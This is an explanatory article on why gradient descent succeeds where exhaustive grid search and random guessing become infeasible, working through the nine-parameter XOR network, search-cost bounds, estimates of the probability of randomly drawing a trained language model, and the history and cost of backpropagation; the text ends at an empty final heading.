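# Exhaustive search versus gradient descent for training neural networks

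## What it means to search for a network's parameters

A neural network is a function that chains together many simple arithmetic units. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. These are the weights, which multiply the signals passing between units, and the biases, which shift each unit's response. A parameter setting is one choice of values for all of them. Training is the search for a setting that gives low error on a collection of examples.

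One could in principle list combinations of parameter values, try them all, and keep the best. This always finds the best combination on the list, but it is feasible only for tiny networks. Practitioners instead use gradient descent, which starts from arbitrary values and repeatedly changes them a little in the direction that reduces the error fastest. It works for networks with trillions of parameters, and researchers have argued since the 1980s about why it so seldom ends at useless values.

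### A network with nine parameters

XOR ("exclusive or") is a function of two inputs, each 0 or 1. It equals 1 when exactly one input is 1. A single unit cannot compute it, because no straight line separates the inputs (0,1) and (1,0) from (0,0) and (1,1). Two extra units between the inputs and the output are enough. Such in-between units are called hidden, and with h₁ and h₂ for their outputs the whole network is:

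h₁ = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b₁)

h₂ = σ(w₃x₁ + w₄x₂ + b₂)

f(x₁, x₂) = σ(v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + c)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The network has nine parameters, made up of six weights (w₁ to w₄, v₁ and v₂) and three biases (b₁, b₂ and c).

Training also needs a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the network is. For XOR, a natural choice is the mean squared error, which is the squared difference between the output and the target t, averaged over the four inputs.

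L = ¼ Σ (f(x₁, x₂) − t)²

Bland (1998), in *Learning XOR*, mapped the loss of exactly this network in unusual detail, and one of his settings is easy to check by hand. Give the first hidden unit weights of −1 and −1 and a bias of 1.5, the second weights of 1 and 1 and a bias of −0.5, and the output unit weights of 1 and 1 and a bias of −1.5. For the input (0,0) the first hidden unit gives σ(1.5) = 0.818 and the second gives σ(−0.5) = 0.378. The output is then σ(0.818 + 0.378 − 1.5) = σ(−0.305) = 0.424. The other inputs go the same way:

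| Input | Target | h₁ | h₂ | Output | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0.818 | 0.378 | 0.424 | 0.180 |
| (0,1) | 1 | 0.622 | 0.622 | 0.437 | 0.317 |
| (1,0) | 1 | 0.622 | 0.622 | 0.437 | 0.317 |
| (1,1) | 0 | 0.378 | 0.818 | 0.424 | 0.180 |

The squared errors add up to 0.995, so the loss is 0.249. This is barely better than the loss of 0.25 for a network with all nine parameters at zero, which outputs 0.5 for every input.

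Yet the setting has the right logic for XOR. If each unit output a hard 0 or 1 instead of a sigmoid's in-between value, the first hidden unit would compute "not both", the second "at least one", and the output unit "both of these hold". The weights are too small to push the sigmoids' outputs close to 0 or 1. When Bland multiplied all nine parameters by 100, the summed error fell to zero to four significant figures.

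The error never reaches exactly zero, because a sigmoid with finite weights cannot output exactly 0 or 1. A network with ReLU hidden units, which are now common, and a plain weighted sum at the output can reach zero. The study notes *Deep Feedforward Networks* give a whole-number solution: f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), where ReLU(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Substituting the four inputs gives 0, 1, 1 and 0.

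### The loss landscape and three ways to search it

Every setting of the nine parameters is a point in a nine-dimensional space, and the loss gives that point a height. The resulting surface is the loss landscape. Nobody can draw it whole, but a slice through it is just a list of numbers. Take Bland's setting and multiply all nine parameters by a common factor:

| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
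|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.2500 | 0.2518 | 0.2488 | 0.201 | 0.050 | 0.00005 |

The loss has a low hump near the start, followed by a long descent. A surface is convex, or bowl-shaped, if the straight line between any two of its points never runs below the surface. Here the average of the losses at factors 0 and 1 is 0.2494, but the loss halfway between them is 0.2518, so the line runs below the surface. Even this toy network therefore has a non-convex loss surface, and moving downhill on it is not guaranteed to reach the lowest point.

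Exhaustive search evaluates every setting on a grid, or every setting the computer's number format allows, and keeps the best, without using the shape of the surface. Bland came about as close to this as anyone could in 1998. He ran through regular nine-dimensional grids with each weight between −30 and 30, and searched more finely where he expected the good regions to end. Of the many millions of settings he tried, several thousand had a summed squared error below 0.01. These fell into sixteen separate regions, which form eight pairs because exchanging the two hidden units changes the setting but not the function. Bland called the regions trays because they have flat floors and steep rims. The number of settings grows exponentially with the number of parameters, so the grid quickly becomes too large to search.

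Random guessing draws whole settings at random until one is good enough. The number of draws it needs depends on the solution density, the probability that a single draw succeeds. For the XOR network with hard 0-or-1 units, and with every parameter drawn independently and uniformly from an interval centred on zero, Bland calculated a density of 0.00076, or about one success in 1,300 draws. The width of the interval doesn't affect this density, because scaling all the parameters by the same positive factor leaves a hard unit's output unchanged. The width does matter for sigmoid units, as the slice above shows, so a density means little without the distribution the parameters were drawn from.

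Local search keeps one current setting and improves it by small changes, using only information from the immediate surroundings. Gradient descent is the main example. The gradient, written ∇L, is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each parameter, and it points in the direction of steepest increase. Each step therefore moves the other way:

new setting = old setting − η∇L

The small positive number η is the learning rate. Stochastic gradient descent, the form normally used, estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time. The backpropagation algorithm calculates all the slopes at once, with little more computation than running the network takes. Without it, gradient descent would be far less practical.

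### Where a local search can stop

Gradient descent stops at parameter settings where the gradient is zero. These are called critical points, and the shape of the loss around them varies a good deal.

The textbook chapter *Optimization and Deep Learning* illustrates local and global minima with the function x·cos(πx) between x = −1 and x = 2. The function has a shallow dip at about x = −0.27, where its value is −0.18, and a much deeper one at about x = 1.09, where its value is −1.05. The shallow dip is a local minimum, meaning that no small change in x gives a lower value. The deep one is the global minimum, the lowest value anywhere in the range. Gradient descent with small steps settles in the shallow dip if it starts from x = −0.5 and reaches the deep one if it starts from x = 0.5. A local minimum is called bad, or in many papers "spurious", if its loss is much higher than the global minimum's.

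A function of two or more variables can also have a saddle point, a critical point from which the function rises in some directions and falls in others. For example, x₁² − x₂² has gradient (2x₁, −2x₂), which is zero at the origin. The origin is a minimum along x₁ and a maximum along x₂.

Curvature helps distinguish the types of critical point. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives, and its eigenvalues give the curvature along a set of perpendicular directions. For x₁² − x₂², they are 2 and −2. A critical point is a local minimum if all the eigenvalues are positive, a local maximum if all are negative, and a saddle point if some are positive and others negative. If some eigenvalues are zero and the rest share a sign, the test is inconclusive. For example, x³ and x⁴ both have zero slope and zero curvature at x = 0, but only x⁴ has a minimum there.

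The XOR network has a point of this kind at the all-zero setting. Every output is 0.5 there, so the network is too high by 0.5 on two inputs and too low by 0.5 on the other two. These errors cancel, which makes the slopes for the output unit's parameters zero. The slopes for the hidden units' parameters are also zero, because the hidden units affect the output only through v₁ and v₂, which are themselves zero. The whole gradient is therefore zero. The Hessian has one eigenvalue of 3/16 and eight eigenvalues of zero, so the test does not determine whether the point is a minimum.

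The all-zero setting is a saddle point. Bland traced paths from it down to each of the sixteen solution regions without the loss ever rising, checking some with steps as small as 0.00001. The saddle is degenerate, with no direction of negative curvature, so the way down begins almost flat. Gradient descent started exactly there would never move, because the gradient is zero.

Several researchers had thought that the XOR loss landscape contained bad local minima, partly because training on XOR often failed. In *XOR has no local minima* (1998), Hamey proved that there are none. In *The local minima of the error surface of the 2-2-1 XOR network* (1999), Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers found regions of local minima, but only where one or both hidden units are saturated, meaning stuck at the flat end of the sigmoid, for at least two of the four inputs. Exact saturation requires infinite weights,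 and they proved that a path of strictly decreasing loss leads from every finite setting of the weights to zero error.

Training can still fail. Bland started gradient descent on a three-unit network from 2,744 settings, one for each combination of the 14 Boolean functions that each unit can compute. Sixteen were already solutions, and 408 led to one. Another 414 did not move, and 1,906 moved a little and then stopped. Bland then searched from the stopping points with a slower method and always found a descending path to a solution. The runs had stalled on plateaus or in narrow trenches where the slope was too small to make progress or pointed the wrong way. A stalled run is therefore weak evidence of a local minimum. The 85 per cent failure rate does not represent ordinary training, because Bland deliberately chose large starting weights, which saturate the units, and smaller ones gave fewer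 failures.

Small changes to the loss can also change the landscape. In *The Loss Surface of XOR Artificial Neural Networks*, Mehta, Zhao and colleagues (2018) studied XOR networks with a somewhat different design and added a penalty on the squared size of every parameter (regularisation). For every penalty strength and network size they tried, the all-zero setting became a bad local minimum. In the Hessian at that point, the error term contributes no curvature in most directions, so even a faint penalty curves all of them upwards and turns the saddle into a shallow minimum. A claim that a network "has no bad local minima" therefore applies only to a particular network, loss and set of data.

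### What counts as a good setting

Arguments about training often slide between three different targets.

The strictest target is the exact global minimum, the lowest loss that any setting achieves. In the sigmoid XOR network, no finite setting is the best, because scaling up a correct setting always lowers the loss further. Bland instead counted a setting as a solution if its summed squared error was below a tolerance, typically 0.1 in his definition and 0.01 in his grid search.

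Reaching a low enough training loss is a far weaker requirement than finding the exact minimum, and a great many parameter settings may satisfy it. Proofs that the exact minimum is hard to find may not establish how hard it is to get near it.

The goal of training is low error on new data, which researchers call good generalisation. A network can match its training examples and still do badly on others, because the error on a finite sample only approximates the true error. *Optimization and Deep Learning* illustrates this with the same function as before. It takes x·cos(πx) as the true error and adds a small ripple, 0.2·cos(5πx), to represent the accidents of a limited sample. The resulting training loss is lowest near x = 1.0, while the true error is lowest near x = 1.1, so minimising the training loss perfectly gives a slightly wrong answer.

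XOR has only four possible inputs, so there is no new data to test a trained network on. Mehta and colleagues instead fed their trained networks values between and around the four corners, from −0.5 to 1.5. Settings that all fitted the corners behaved differently in between, and those with more weights at zero tended to be steadier under small disturbances. The choice among minima matters on larger problems, where a network has many minima, often infinitely many, and only some generalise well, as *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) notes.

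In practice, training has to reach a low enough training loss and low error on new data, but not the exact minimum of the loss. This makes gradient descent's task easier than finding the single lowest point, though it does not by itself explain why the method works.

### Why success is surprising

Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, a language model from late 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Its landscape has as many dimensions, so nobody can map it as Bland mapped the nine-dimensional one. Gradient descent uses only the slope at the current setting. Simple local methods like this usually do not get trapped, although *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) observes that one would expect them to, because the landscapes of deep networks are non-convex, with numerous local minima, saddle points and plateaus. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks*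 (2026) still calls the success of these methods "surprising and counterintuitive".

*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen et al., 2026) points out that the success of gradient descent cannot be explained entirely by some general reason for loss landscapes to be benign, whatever the task. XOR is the smallest member of a family of functions called parity, in which the output is 1 when an odd number of the inputs in some hidden subset are 1. A network of modest size can represent any parity function exactly. Yet under the standard model of what gradients reveal about the data, gradient descent cannot learn the family in a number of steps polynomial in the number of inputs. An explanation of why local search succeeds on language and images must therefore also explain why it fails on parity.

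## What exhaustive search costs

Suppose each of a network's d parameters may take k different values. Each of the k values of the first parameter can go with any of the k values of the second, each of those pairs with any of the k values of the third, and so on:

number of settings = k × k × … × k = k^d

The XOR network has nine parameters, so trying ten values for each gives 10^9 settings. A computer that evaluates the loss of a million settings a second takes 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. Ten values are enough for this network. If they are evenly spaced from −30 to 30, the grid includes a setting where the first hidden unit has weights of 10 and 10 and a bias of −3.33, the second has weights of −10 and −10 and a bias of 16.67, and the output unit has weights of 16.67 and 16.67 and a bias of −23.33. The summed squared error of this setting is about 0.00001, far below the tolerances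 Bland used.

A common teaching example is a network that recognises handwritten digits in images of 28 by 28 pixels. It has 784 inputs, 30 hidden units and 10 outputs, one for each digit. That makes 23,520 weights into the hidden layer, 300 into the output layer and 40 biases, for a total of 23,860 parameters, which is tiny by 2026 standards. Trying ten values for each parameter would mean testing 10^23860 combinations. Trying only two values for each would still mean testing about 10^7182, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

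The size of the grid depends far more on the number of parameters than on the number of values tried for each. Trying two values instead of ten makes the XOR network's grid about two million times smaller, but the digit classifier's grid would still be far too large to search.

### The largest network within reach

The table gives the time a full search takes at a million evaluations a second.

| Parameters | Two values each | Ten values each |
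|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.0005 seconds | 17 minutes |
| 12 | 0.004 seconds | 12 days |
| 15 | 0.03 seconds | 32 years |
| 20 | 1 second | 3 million years |
| 30 | 18 minutes | 3 × 10^16 years |
| 50 | 36 years | 3 × 10^36 years |
| 23,860 | 10^7169 years | 10^23846 years |

So a "reasonable size" for exhaustive search is about a dozen parameters with ten values each, or about forty with two. Better hardware raises this limit very little. A machine a trillion times faster could search 25 parameters at ten values, or 84 at two, in a year. If every atom in the observable universe had been such a machine since the Big Bang, they would have searched 115 parameters at ten values.

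Even a million settings a second is optimistic for all but very small networks, because each evaluation of the loss requires running the network on every training example. For the digit classifier, with the usual 60,000 training images, that takes about 1.4 billion multiplications per setting.

Searching every value the number format allows is harder still. A standard 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion bit patterns, so even the XOR network has about 5 × 10^86 settings at that precision. The search would take 150 million years at 8 bits per parameter and 19 hours at 4 bits.

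People do run complete enumerations within these limits. *Are Neural Networks Collision Resistant?* (2025) studies pairs of weight settings that make a network produce the same output. To check a theoretical prediction, the researchers enumerated all 2^N settings of networks with N two-valued weights, up to N = 20, or about a million settings. Part of the computation was the next step, comparing settings with one another and then pairs with pairs.

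In *Practical trade-offs in neural network optimization*, Somefun, Owolabi and Longe (2025) compared brute-force search with gradient descent on two small, standard datasets. Iris is used to predict a flower's species from four measurements, and Diabetes to predict a number that describes how a patient's disease progresses. Brute force took longer than gradient descent but reached a lower loss, and gradient descent sometimes settled in local minima. Brute force also used less memory, which surprised the researchers. It needs less because it stores only the current setting and the best one so far, while gradient descent also stores the slopes and the intermediate results needed to calculate them.

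The count above limits this result to very small networks. The smallest possible network for Iris, with four inputs, three outputs and no hidden units, has 15 parameters, and searching a grid with ten values for each would take 32 years at the rate in the table. Adding three hidden units brings the total to 27 parameters. Somefun and colleagues describe brute force as trying "every conceivable parameter setup", but this can only mean every setting on a short list. A lower loss from a grid is also weak evidence against gradient descent itself, because gradient descent started from the best grid point, with small enough steps, would end at least as low. The comparison is better read as evidence that some of the gradient descent runs started badly or stopped early, and Somefun and colleagues themselves suggest combining the two methods.

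Grid search is still common for hyperparameters, the few settings that training does not choose, such as the learning rate. The number of configurations still grows exponentially with the number of hyperparameters, but there are far fewer hyperparameters than weights. *Practical Recommendations for Gradient-Based Training of Deep Architectures* (Bengio, 2012) gives the example of five hyperparameters with six values each, which make 7,776 configurations. *ExaTune* (2026) describes software that evaluates every point on such a grid. Each point takes a lot of compute because the software trains and tests several new models, each with a different part of the data held out.

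### Why a cleverer grid does not help

Trying every point looks wasteful, since a loss doesn't jump about at random. If one setting has a very high loss, its close neighbours have high losses too, and a sensible searcher would skip them. How much this saves depends on how fast the loss can change. Mathematicians call a function f Lipschitz, with constant L, if for every pair of points x and y

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L‖x − y‖

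Here ‖x − y‖ is the largest difference in any one coordinate. In effect L is a speed limit on the function's slope.

Suppose each of the d parameters runs from 0 to 1, and moving every parameter by at most r changes the loss by at most Lr. To find a point whose loss is within ε of the global minimum, a grid search divides each axis into m equal intervals, which makes m^d cells, and evaluates the loss at the centre of each cell. The global minimum lies in one of these cells, at most 1/(2m) from the centre in any coordinate, so the loss at that centre is at most L/(2m) above the minimum. Setting m = L/(2ε) makes this bound equal to ε, so the search needs (L/(2ε))^d evaluations.

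No other method can promise the same accuracy with substantially fewer queries. Nesterov (2012) proves this in a few lines in *Intrinsic complexity of Black-Box Optimization*, using a "resisting oracle", an imaginary opponent who answers the searcher's queries and chooses the function only after the search has stopped. The opponent answers 0 every time. If the searcher has made fewer than m^d queries, at least one of the m^d cells contains no query. The opponent then chooses a function that is 0 everywhere except inside that cell, where it descends at slope L to a value of −L/(2m) at the centre. This function agrees with every answer and obeys the speed limit, yet the best value the searcher found is too high by L/(2m), which is ε.

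The argument covers methods that choose each query based on earlier answers, because a run of zeros only rules out locations for the pit. *A Distributional View of High Dimensional Optimization* (Benning, 2025) shows that the best possible method saves at most one evaluation over a well-laid grid. Sidford (2020), in *Introduction to Optimization Theory*, reaches a similar result in one dimension by elementary steps. For L = 2 and ε = 0.01, his grid uses 101 evaluations, and he proves that every method needs at least 98.

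If exhaustive search needs 100 evaluations for one parameter, it needs 100^n for n parameters. *Notes on Convex Optimization* (2015), a reader's notes on Nesterov's textbook, covers the case of ten parameters with the same L and ε. The bound is 100^10, or 10^20, evaluations, which would take at least 31,250,000 years according to the notes. That corresponds to roughly 100,000 evaluations a second. At a million a second, the search would take about 3 million years, for a problem with one more parameter than the XOR network.

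Knowing the gradient at every queried point does not help either, because Benning's opponent can round off the rim and floor of the pit so that the slope changes gradually and the gradient is also zero at every queried point. Smoothness does reduce the number of evaluations needed. If L limits how fast the gradient changes, the pit has to be wider to reach the same depth, and the number of evaluations grows like (L/ε)^(d/2) instead of (L/ε)^d. More generally, a limit on the r-th derivatives gives (L/ε)^(d/r). Halving the exponent helps substantially with ten parameters, but the digit classifier still has an exponent of 11,930.

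Random sampling has the same problem. *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017) shows that the error guaranteed by n uniformly random points shrinks like n^(−1/d), apart from logarithmic factors. Halving that error thus takes about 2^d times as many points, which is 1,024 times as many for ten parameters and 10^7182 times as many for the digit classifier. An adaptive method called LIPO draws random candidates and evaluates only those that could improve on the best value so far, given the speed limit. Serré, Beja-Battais and colleagues proved in *LIPO+* (2024) that methods of this family quickly turn into plain random search as the number of dimensions rises, and they checked the proof by computer in the language Lean. This happens because the points already tried rule out almost none of a high-dimensional space.

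### What real losses escape

All of this concerns the worst function that obeys the limit on how fast it can change. That function is flat everywhere the search looks, so its values and slopes give no hint of where to look next. Benning points out that grid search is optimal only because this worst case offers no information to use. When information is available, a method should use it, but grid search never does.

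The assumption that every answer may be uninformative usually doesn't hold for training losses. At most settings of a real network the gradient is not zero, and with thousands of parameters, even a rough indication of which direction lowers the loss helps a great deal. But this depends on the task. For the parity functions, which gradient descent cannot learn efficiently, the gradient carries almost no information about which inputs matter, and the landscape is much closer to the opponent's.

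The opponent's function also has just one small pit, and the searcher must match its depth to within ε. Training only requires a low enough loss, and even for XOR, the loss is low enough in sixteen separate regions of weight space.

If the searcher settles for a point where the gradient is nearly zero, the number of dimensions drops out of the bound altogether. Suppose again that L limits how fast the gradient changes. A gradient descent step with learning rate 1/L then lowers the loss by at least ‖∇f‖²/(2L), where ‖∇f‖ is now the ordinary length of the gradient. As long as that length exceeds ε, each step gains at least ε²/(2L). The total gain cannot exceed the gap between the starting loss f(x₀) and the minimum f*, so the search must reach a gradient no longer than ε within

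2L(f(x₀) − f*)/ε²

steps, the bound in Sidford's lecture. With L = 2, ε = 0.01 and a starting loss 1 above the minimum, that is 40,000 steps. Kornowski and Shamir (2022), in *Oracle Complexity in Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization*, draw the contrast: finding the global minimum of a non-convex function is generally infeasible in high dimensions, while finding a nearly stationary point takes a number of gradient calculations of order 1/ε², whatever the dimension.

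In the formula, L may grow as a network grows, and the bound requires a smooth loss, which ReLU units do not give because they have sharp corners. The larger problem is that the bound is for reaching a point with almost no gradient, which need not have a low loss. The XOR network's all-zero setting is an example.

Classical theory closes this gap by assumption. One version, the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, requires the gradient to be large wherever the loss is far above its minimum:

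μ(f(x) − f*) ≤ ½‖∇f(x)‖²

for some positive number μ. Every gradient descent step then multiplies the excess loss by at most 1 − μ/L. If μ/L is 0.01, for instance, 459 steps cut the excess a hundredfold in any number of dimensions. But the inequality also implies that every critical point is a global minimum, and the XOR network's all-zero saddle is enough to violate it. Benning considers the assumption unrealistic for machine learning and studies randomly chosen functions instead, which are unlikely to be flat at every point a searcher tries.

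So the lower bound shows that no efficient method is guaranteed to work on every Lipschitz function. It doesn't determine how hard any particular training problem is. It also doesn't apply to algorithms that use the network's structure and the data directly instead of querying the loss point by point, and exact algorithms of that kind can be faster than grid search.

### The cost of guessing

Random guessing needs no grid and no slope, and its cost follows from a single number, the solution density p. The first draw costs one evaluation. With probability 1 − p it fails, and the search is back where it began. The expected number of draws E therefore satisfies

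E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p

If each random draw succeeds with probability p, the probability that n draws all fail is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−pn), so a 95 per cent chance of success requires about 3/p draws. For the hard-unit XOR network, with Bland's density of 0.00076, that is about 3,900 draws, compared with a billion points in the full ten-value grid.

Guessing takes fewer evaluations than a full grid when solutions are dense enough that 1/p is smaller than k^d. Suppose a network works only if every parameter falls in the right tenth of its range. Then p = 10^(−d), and guessing takes 10^d draws on average, the same as the number of points in a ten-value grid. Now suppose that only s of the parameters have to be right and the others can take any value. Guessing then takes 10^s draws on average, but the grid still has 10^d points, nearly all of which only vary parameters that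 don't matter. By this measure, the hard-unit XOR network, with a density of about 10^(−3.1), behaves as if only three of its nine parameters had to fall in the right tenth.

Guessing relies on solutions being abundant, and its randomness contributes little. Trying the points of a grid in shuffled order and stopping at the first good one would also take about 1/p evaluations or slightly fewer, where p is now the share of good points on the grid.

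Hidden units are interchangeable, so every solution for the digit classifier has about 2.7 × 10^32 copies, one for each ordering of its 30 hidden units. If a solution required only that each parameter have the right sign, these copies would reduce the expected number of guesses from 10^7182 to 10^7150. Guessing is practical only when solutions are far more common than this, chiefly because some parameters hardly matter or can compensate for one another.

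Counting successes cannot measure a very small density. A billion failed draws show only that p is probably below three in a billion. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) therefore started from a network that gradient descent had found and estimated how much of the parameter space behaves like it. They wanted to test the volume hypothesis, the claim that networks that generalise well fill most of the low-loss region.

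### The odds of drawing a trained language model

Scherlis and Belrose start from the trained network, which they call the anchor. They pick a random direction in parameter space and use a binary search to find how far they can move along it before the network's behaviour changes by a fixed amount. They measure this change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two networks predict the same probabilities and grows as the predictions separate. Their main estimates use a limit of 0.01 nats on average, where a nat is the natural-logarithm unit of information. Repeating the search in many directions maps out a region around the anchor that contains the straight line from the anchor to each of its points. They call the size of this region the local volume.

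In n dimensions, a region's volume is proportional to the average of rⁿ, where r is the distance to the region's edge in a random direction. This volume can be infinite. In one of Scherlis and Belrose's tests, on images of handwritten digits, some pixels were never used, so the weights attached to them could take any value without effect. Scherlis and Belrose avoid infinite volumes by weighting each point by its probability density under the distribution from which training draws its starting values. The local volume is then the probability that a random initialisation lands inside the region.

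Because r is raised to the power n, small differences in r have a huge effect on the average. In a network of 31 million parameters, a direction whose r is 1 per cent longer counts about 10^134,000 times as much. Nearly all the volume lies along rare, unusually flat directions, which a random choice almost never hits, so the simple average comes out millions of orders of magnitude too small. Scherlis and Belrose reduced the error by choosing flat directions more often and then correcting the average for the uneven choice, a technique called importance sampling. To find the flat directions, they used the records of each parameter's squared slope that Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, keeps. In trials on a network of 4,810 parameters, this clearly raised the estimate. To their surprise, using the full matrix of second derivatives hardly improved on the simple average.

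They applied the method to Pythia 31M, a small language model, and measured the KL divergence on 20 passages of text. The estimated chance of drawing a network from this region at initialisation was about one in 10^(3.6 × 10^8), a 1 followed by 360 million zeros. Spread evenly across the parameters, that is a chance of less than one in 10^11 for each.

This estimate is very unlikely to be far too high. By Markov's inequality, which limits how often a positive random quantity can far exceed its average, the chance of overestimating the volume by a factor of 10^100 is at most one in 10^100. An error of that size would be negligible in a figure with 360 million zeros. But the real probability may be much higher than the estimate, and Scherlis and Belrose have no way yet to tell by how much.

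The probability would be tiny even with a much looser limit than 0.01 nats. In the experiments, the estimated probability grew roughly as the n/2-th power of the limit. On that trend, a limit a hundred times looser would multiply it by about 10^(31 million), and the odds would still be around one in 10^(3.3 × 10^8).

The estimate covers only networks that behave almost identically to this copy of Pythia 31M. It excludes networks that predict text equally well but spread their probabilities differently. It also excludes exact copies of Pythia with the hidden units in another order, unless they happen to lie close by. Since every network inside the region has nearly the same loss as Pythia 31M, the density of all networks that good is at least as large as the local volume. It could be larger by a factor that nobody has measured for a language model. The p in the 1/p formula is this total density,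 which on very simple tasks is high enough for guessing to succeed.

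## How backpropagation made gradient descent cheap (1970 to 1986)

Exhaustive search and random guessing need only the value of the loss at each setting of the parameters. Gradient descent also needs the slope for every parameter. The obvious way to get the slopes is to change one parameter slightly, run the network again to see how the loss moved, and repeat this for every other parameter, which takes at least one run per parameter. Reverse-mode differentiation gives all the slopes exactly, with about as much computation as two or three runs. Its application to neural networks is called backpropagation.

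Several people found the method independently. Griewank (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, reports that Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish student, had the idea in 1970. Linnainmaa wanted to know how rounding errors in a long calculation affect its result, and found that he could work out the effect of every intermediate value by going through the calculation backwards. He did not present this as an efficient way to calculate gradients, and he published nothing from his thesis in English until 1976. Griewank credits Gerardi Ostrowski with using the same idea about five years earlier, in models of chemical processes.

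Paul Werbos brought the method to neural networks. His 1974 Harvard thesis contained the algorithm and a general theorem behind it, according to the National Space Society's *Paul Werbos Biography*. The essay *backstory of backpropagation* recounts his claim that he had the algorithm in 1971 but could not get it published until about 1982. David Parker and Yann Le Cun had developed similar procedures by 1985. The version that spread appeared in Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams's *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (1985) and their short *Nature* paper, *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986).

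### One path through the XOR network

The forward pass is the ordinary calculation of a network's output. In the XOR network at Bland's setting, it gave h₁ = h₂ = 0.622 and f = 0.437 for the input (0,1), whose target is 1.

Now follow the weight w₂, which connects x₂ to the first hidden unit. A change in w₂ changes that unit's total input, which changes h₁, which changes the output unit's total input, which changes f, which changes the error. The chain rule of calculus multiplies the rates of change along this path. Backpropagation starts at the error and works back:

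| Link in the path | Rate of change | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Error with respect to the output f | 2(f − t) | −1.127 |
| Output with respect to its total input | f(1 − f) | 0.246 |
| That total input with respect to h₁ | v₁ | 1 |
| h₁ with respect to its total input | h₁(1 − h₁) | 0.235 |
| That total input with respect to w₂ | x₂ | 1 |

The product is −0.0651, so raising w₂ by 0.01 would lower the squared error on this example by about 0.00065.

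Working backwards saves effort because the paths share their later links. The product of the first two rates, −0.277, is the sensitivity of the error to the output unit's total input. All nine parameters need this number, and the backward pass calculates it once. Multiplying it by h₁ gives the slope for v₁, which is −0.173, and by itself it is the slope for the bias c. Carrying it back one layer gives −0.0651 for the first hidden unit, which in turn supplies the slopes for w₁, w₂ and b₁. Writing δ for a unit's sensitivity, the rule for any hidden unit j is

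δⱼ = hⱼ(1 − hⱼ) × Σₖ wₖⱼδₖ

where the sum runs over the units k that unit j feeds, and wₖⱼ is the weight from j to k. The slope for a weight is the δ of the unit it leads into, multiplied by the signal it carries.

The loss is the average over all four inputs, so the slopes must be averaged too. For w₂, the input (0,1) contributes −0.0651 and the input (1,1) contributes +0.0487. The other two contribute nothing, because x₂ is zero there. The average is −0.0041. The same calculation for the other parameters gives:

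| Parameter | w₁, w₂ | b₁ | w₃, w₄ | b₂ | v₁, v₂ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of the loss | −0.0041 | −0.0127 | −0.0086 | −0.0127 | −0.0243 | −0.0349 |

Every slope is negative, so a gradient descent step raises every parameter. With a learning rate of 1, w₂ moves from −1 to −0.9959 and c from −1.5 to −1.4651, and the loss falls from 0.2488 to 0.2462. Based on the slopes alone, the loss would fall by 0.0029, but it falls by 0.0026 because the loss surface curves. The step raises all four outputs, including the two that should be 0, because the outputs are too low on average and correcting that reduces the loss fastest.

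Repeated gradient steps usually solve XOR. Rumelhart and colleagues trained networks on it hundreds of times, starting from small random weights. The randomness matters because hidden units that start with identical weights get identical slopes and stay identical. Their student Yves Chauvin found that networks with eight hidden units took about 450 presentations of the patterns to train at a learning rate of 0.1 and about 68 at 0.75. Training became unstable at higher rates.

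Only two of the XOR runs failed, both in networks with two hidden units. The network still gave 0.5 for two of the four inputs after 6,587 presentations, and Rumelhart and colleagues called this a local minimum. Hamey's later proof makes that unlikely. The details Rumelhart's group reported fit a plateau better, since more training only made the weights larger and a learning rate of 0.5 or more let the network escape. Still, they found only one other such case among the many other problems they tried, and concluded that local minima were not a serious obstacle in practice.

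### What the whole gradient costs

The digit classifier from the previous section has 23,820 weights, so a forward pass on one image takes 23,820 multiplications. The backward pass takes one multiplication per weight to compute its slope, 300 more to carry the sensitivities back through the output weights, and about 90 for the derivatives of the sigmoids, or about 24,200 in total. Computing the loss and all 23,860 slopes therefore takes about twice as many multiplications as computing the loss alone.

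In a deeper network the ratio is closer to three, because each multiplication of a weight by a signal in the forward pass leads to two in the backward pass, one for the weight's slope and one for the signal's sensitivity. The digit classifier avoids most of the second kind because it doesn't need the sensitivities of the pixels. Griewank gives a ratio of exactly three for calculations made of additions and multiplications, counting only the multiplications. He also quotes the optimisation researcher Philip Wolfe, who observed in 1982 that the ratio in practice was usually 1.5. The ratio does not depend on the number of parameters. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of Yurii Nesterov's work, calls this the cheap gradient principle and says that until the 1980s it had seemed almost obvious that computing the gradient of a function of n variables would take n times as much computation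 as the function itself.

The obvious method, finite differences, takes one evaluation at the current setting and one more for each parameter, or 23,861 evaluations for the digit classifier. Over 60,000 training images, that is about 34 trillion multiplications for a single step, compared with 2.9 billion for backpropagation. Reusing results from the parts of the network that a small change doesn't affect would save some of this work, but in a deep network a change to an early weight alters almost everything after it. Finite differences would also give only approximate slopes, whereas backpropagation's are exact apart from rounding.

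Backpropagation's efficiency depends on the loss being a single number. Griewank points out that for functions with many outputs, the computation needed to find all the slopes generally grows in proportion to the number of outputs. Forward differentiation instead needs one pass for each input variable, as *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) explains, so it suits functions with few inputs and many outputs. Training has millions of inputs, the parameters, and one output.

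Backpropagation's speed requires extra memory, because the backward pass needs the intermediate values from the forward pass in reverse order. In the simplest implementation, memory use grows in proportion to the number of operations. Checkpointing can reduce it greatly by storing only some of the values and recalculating the others when needed.

### How many steps it takes

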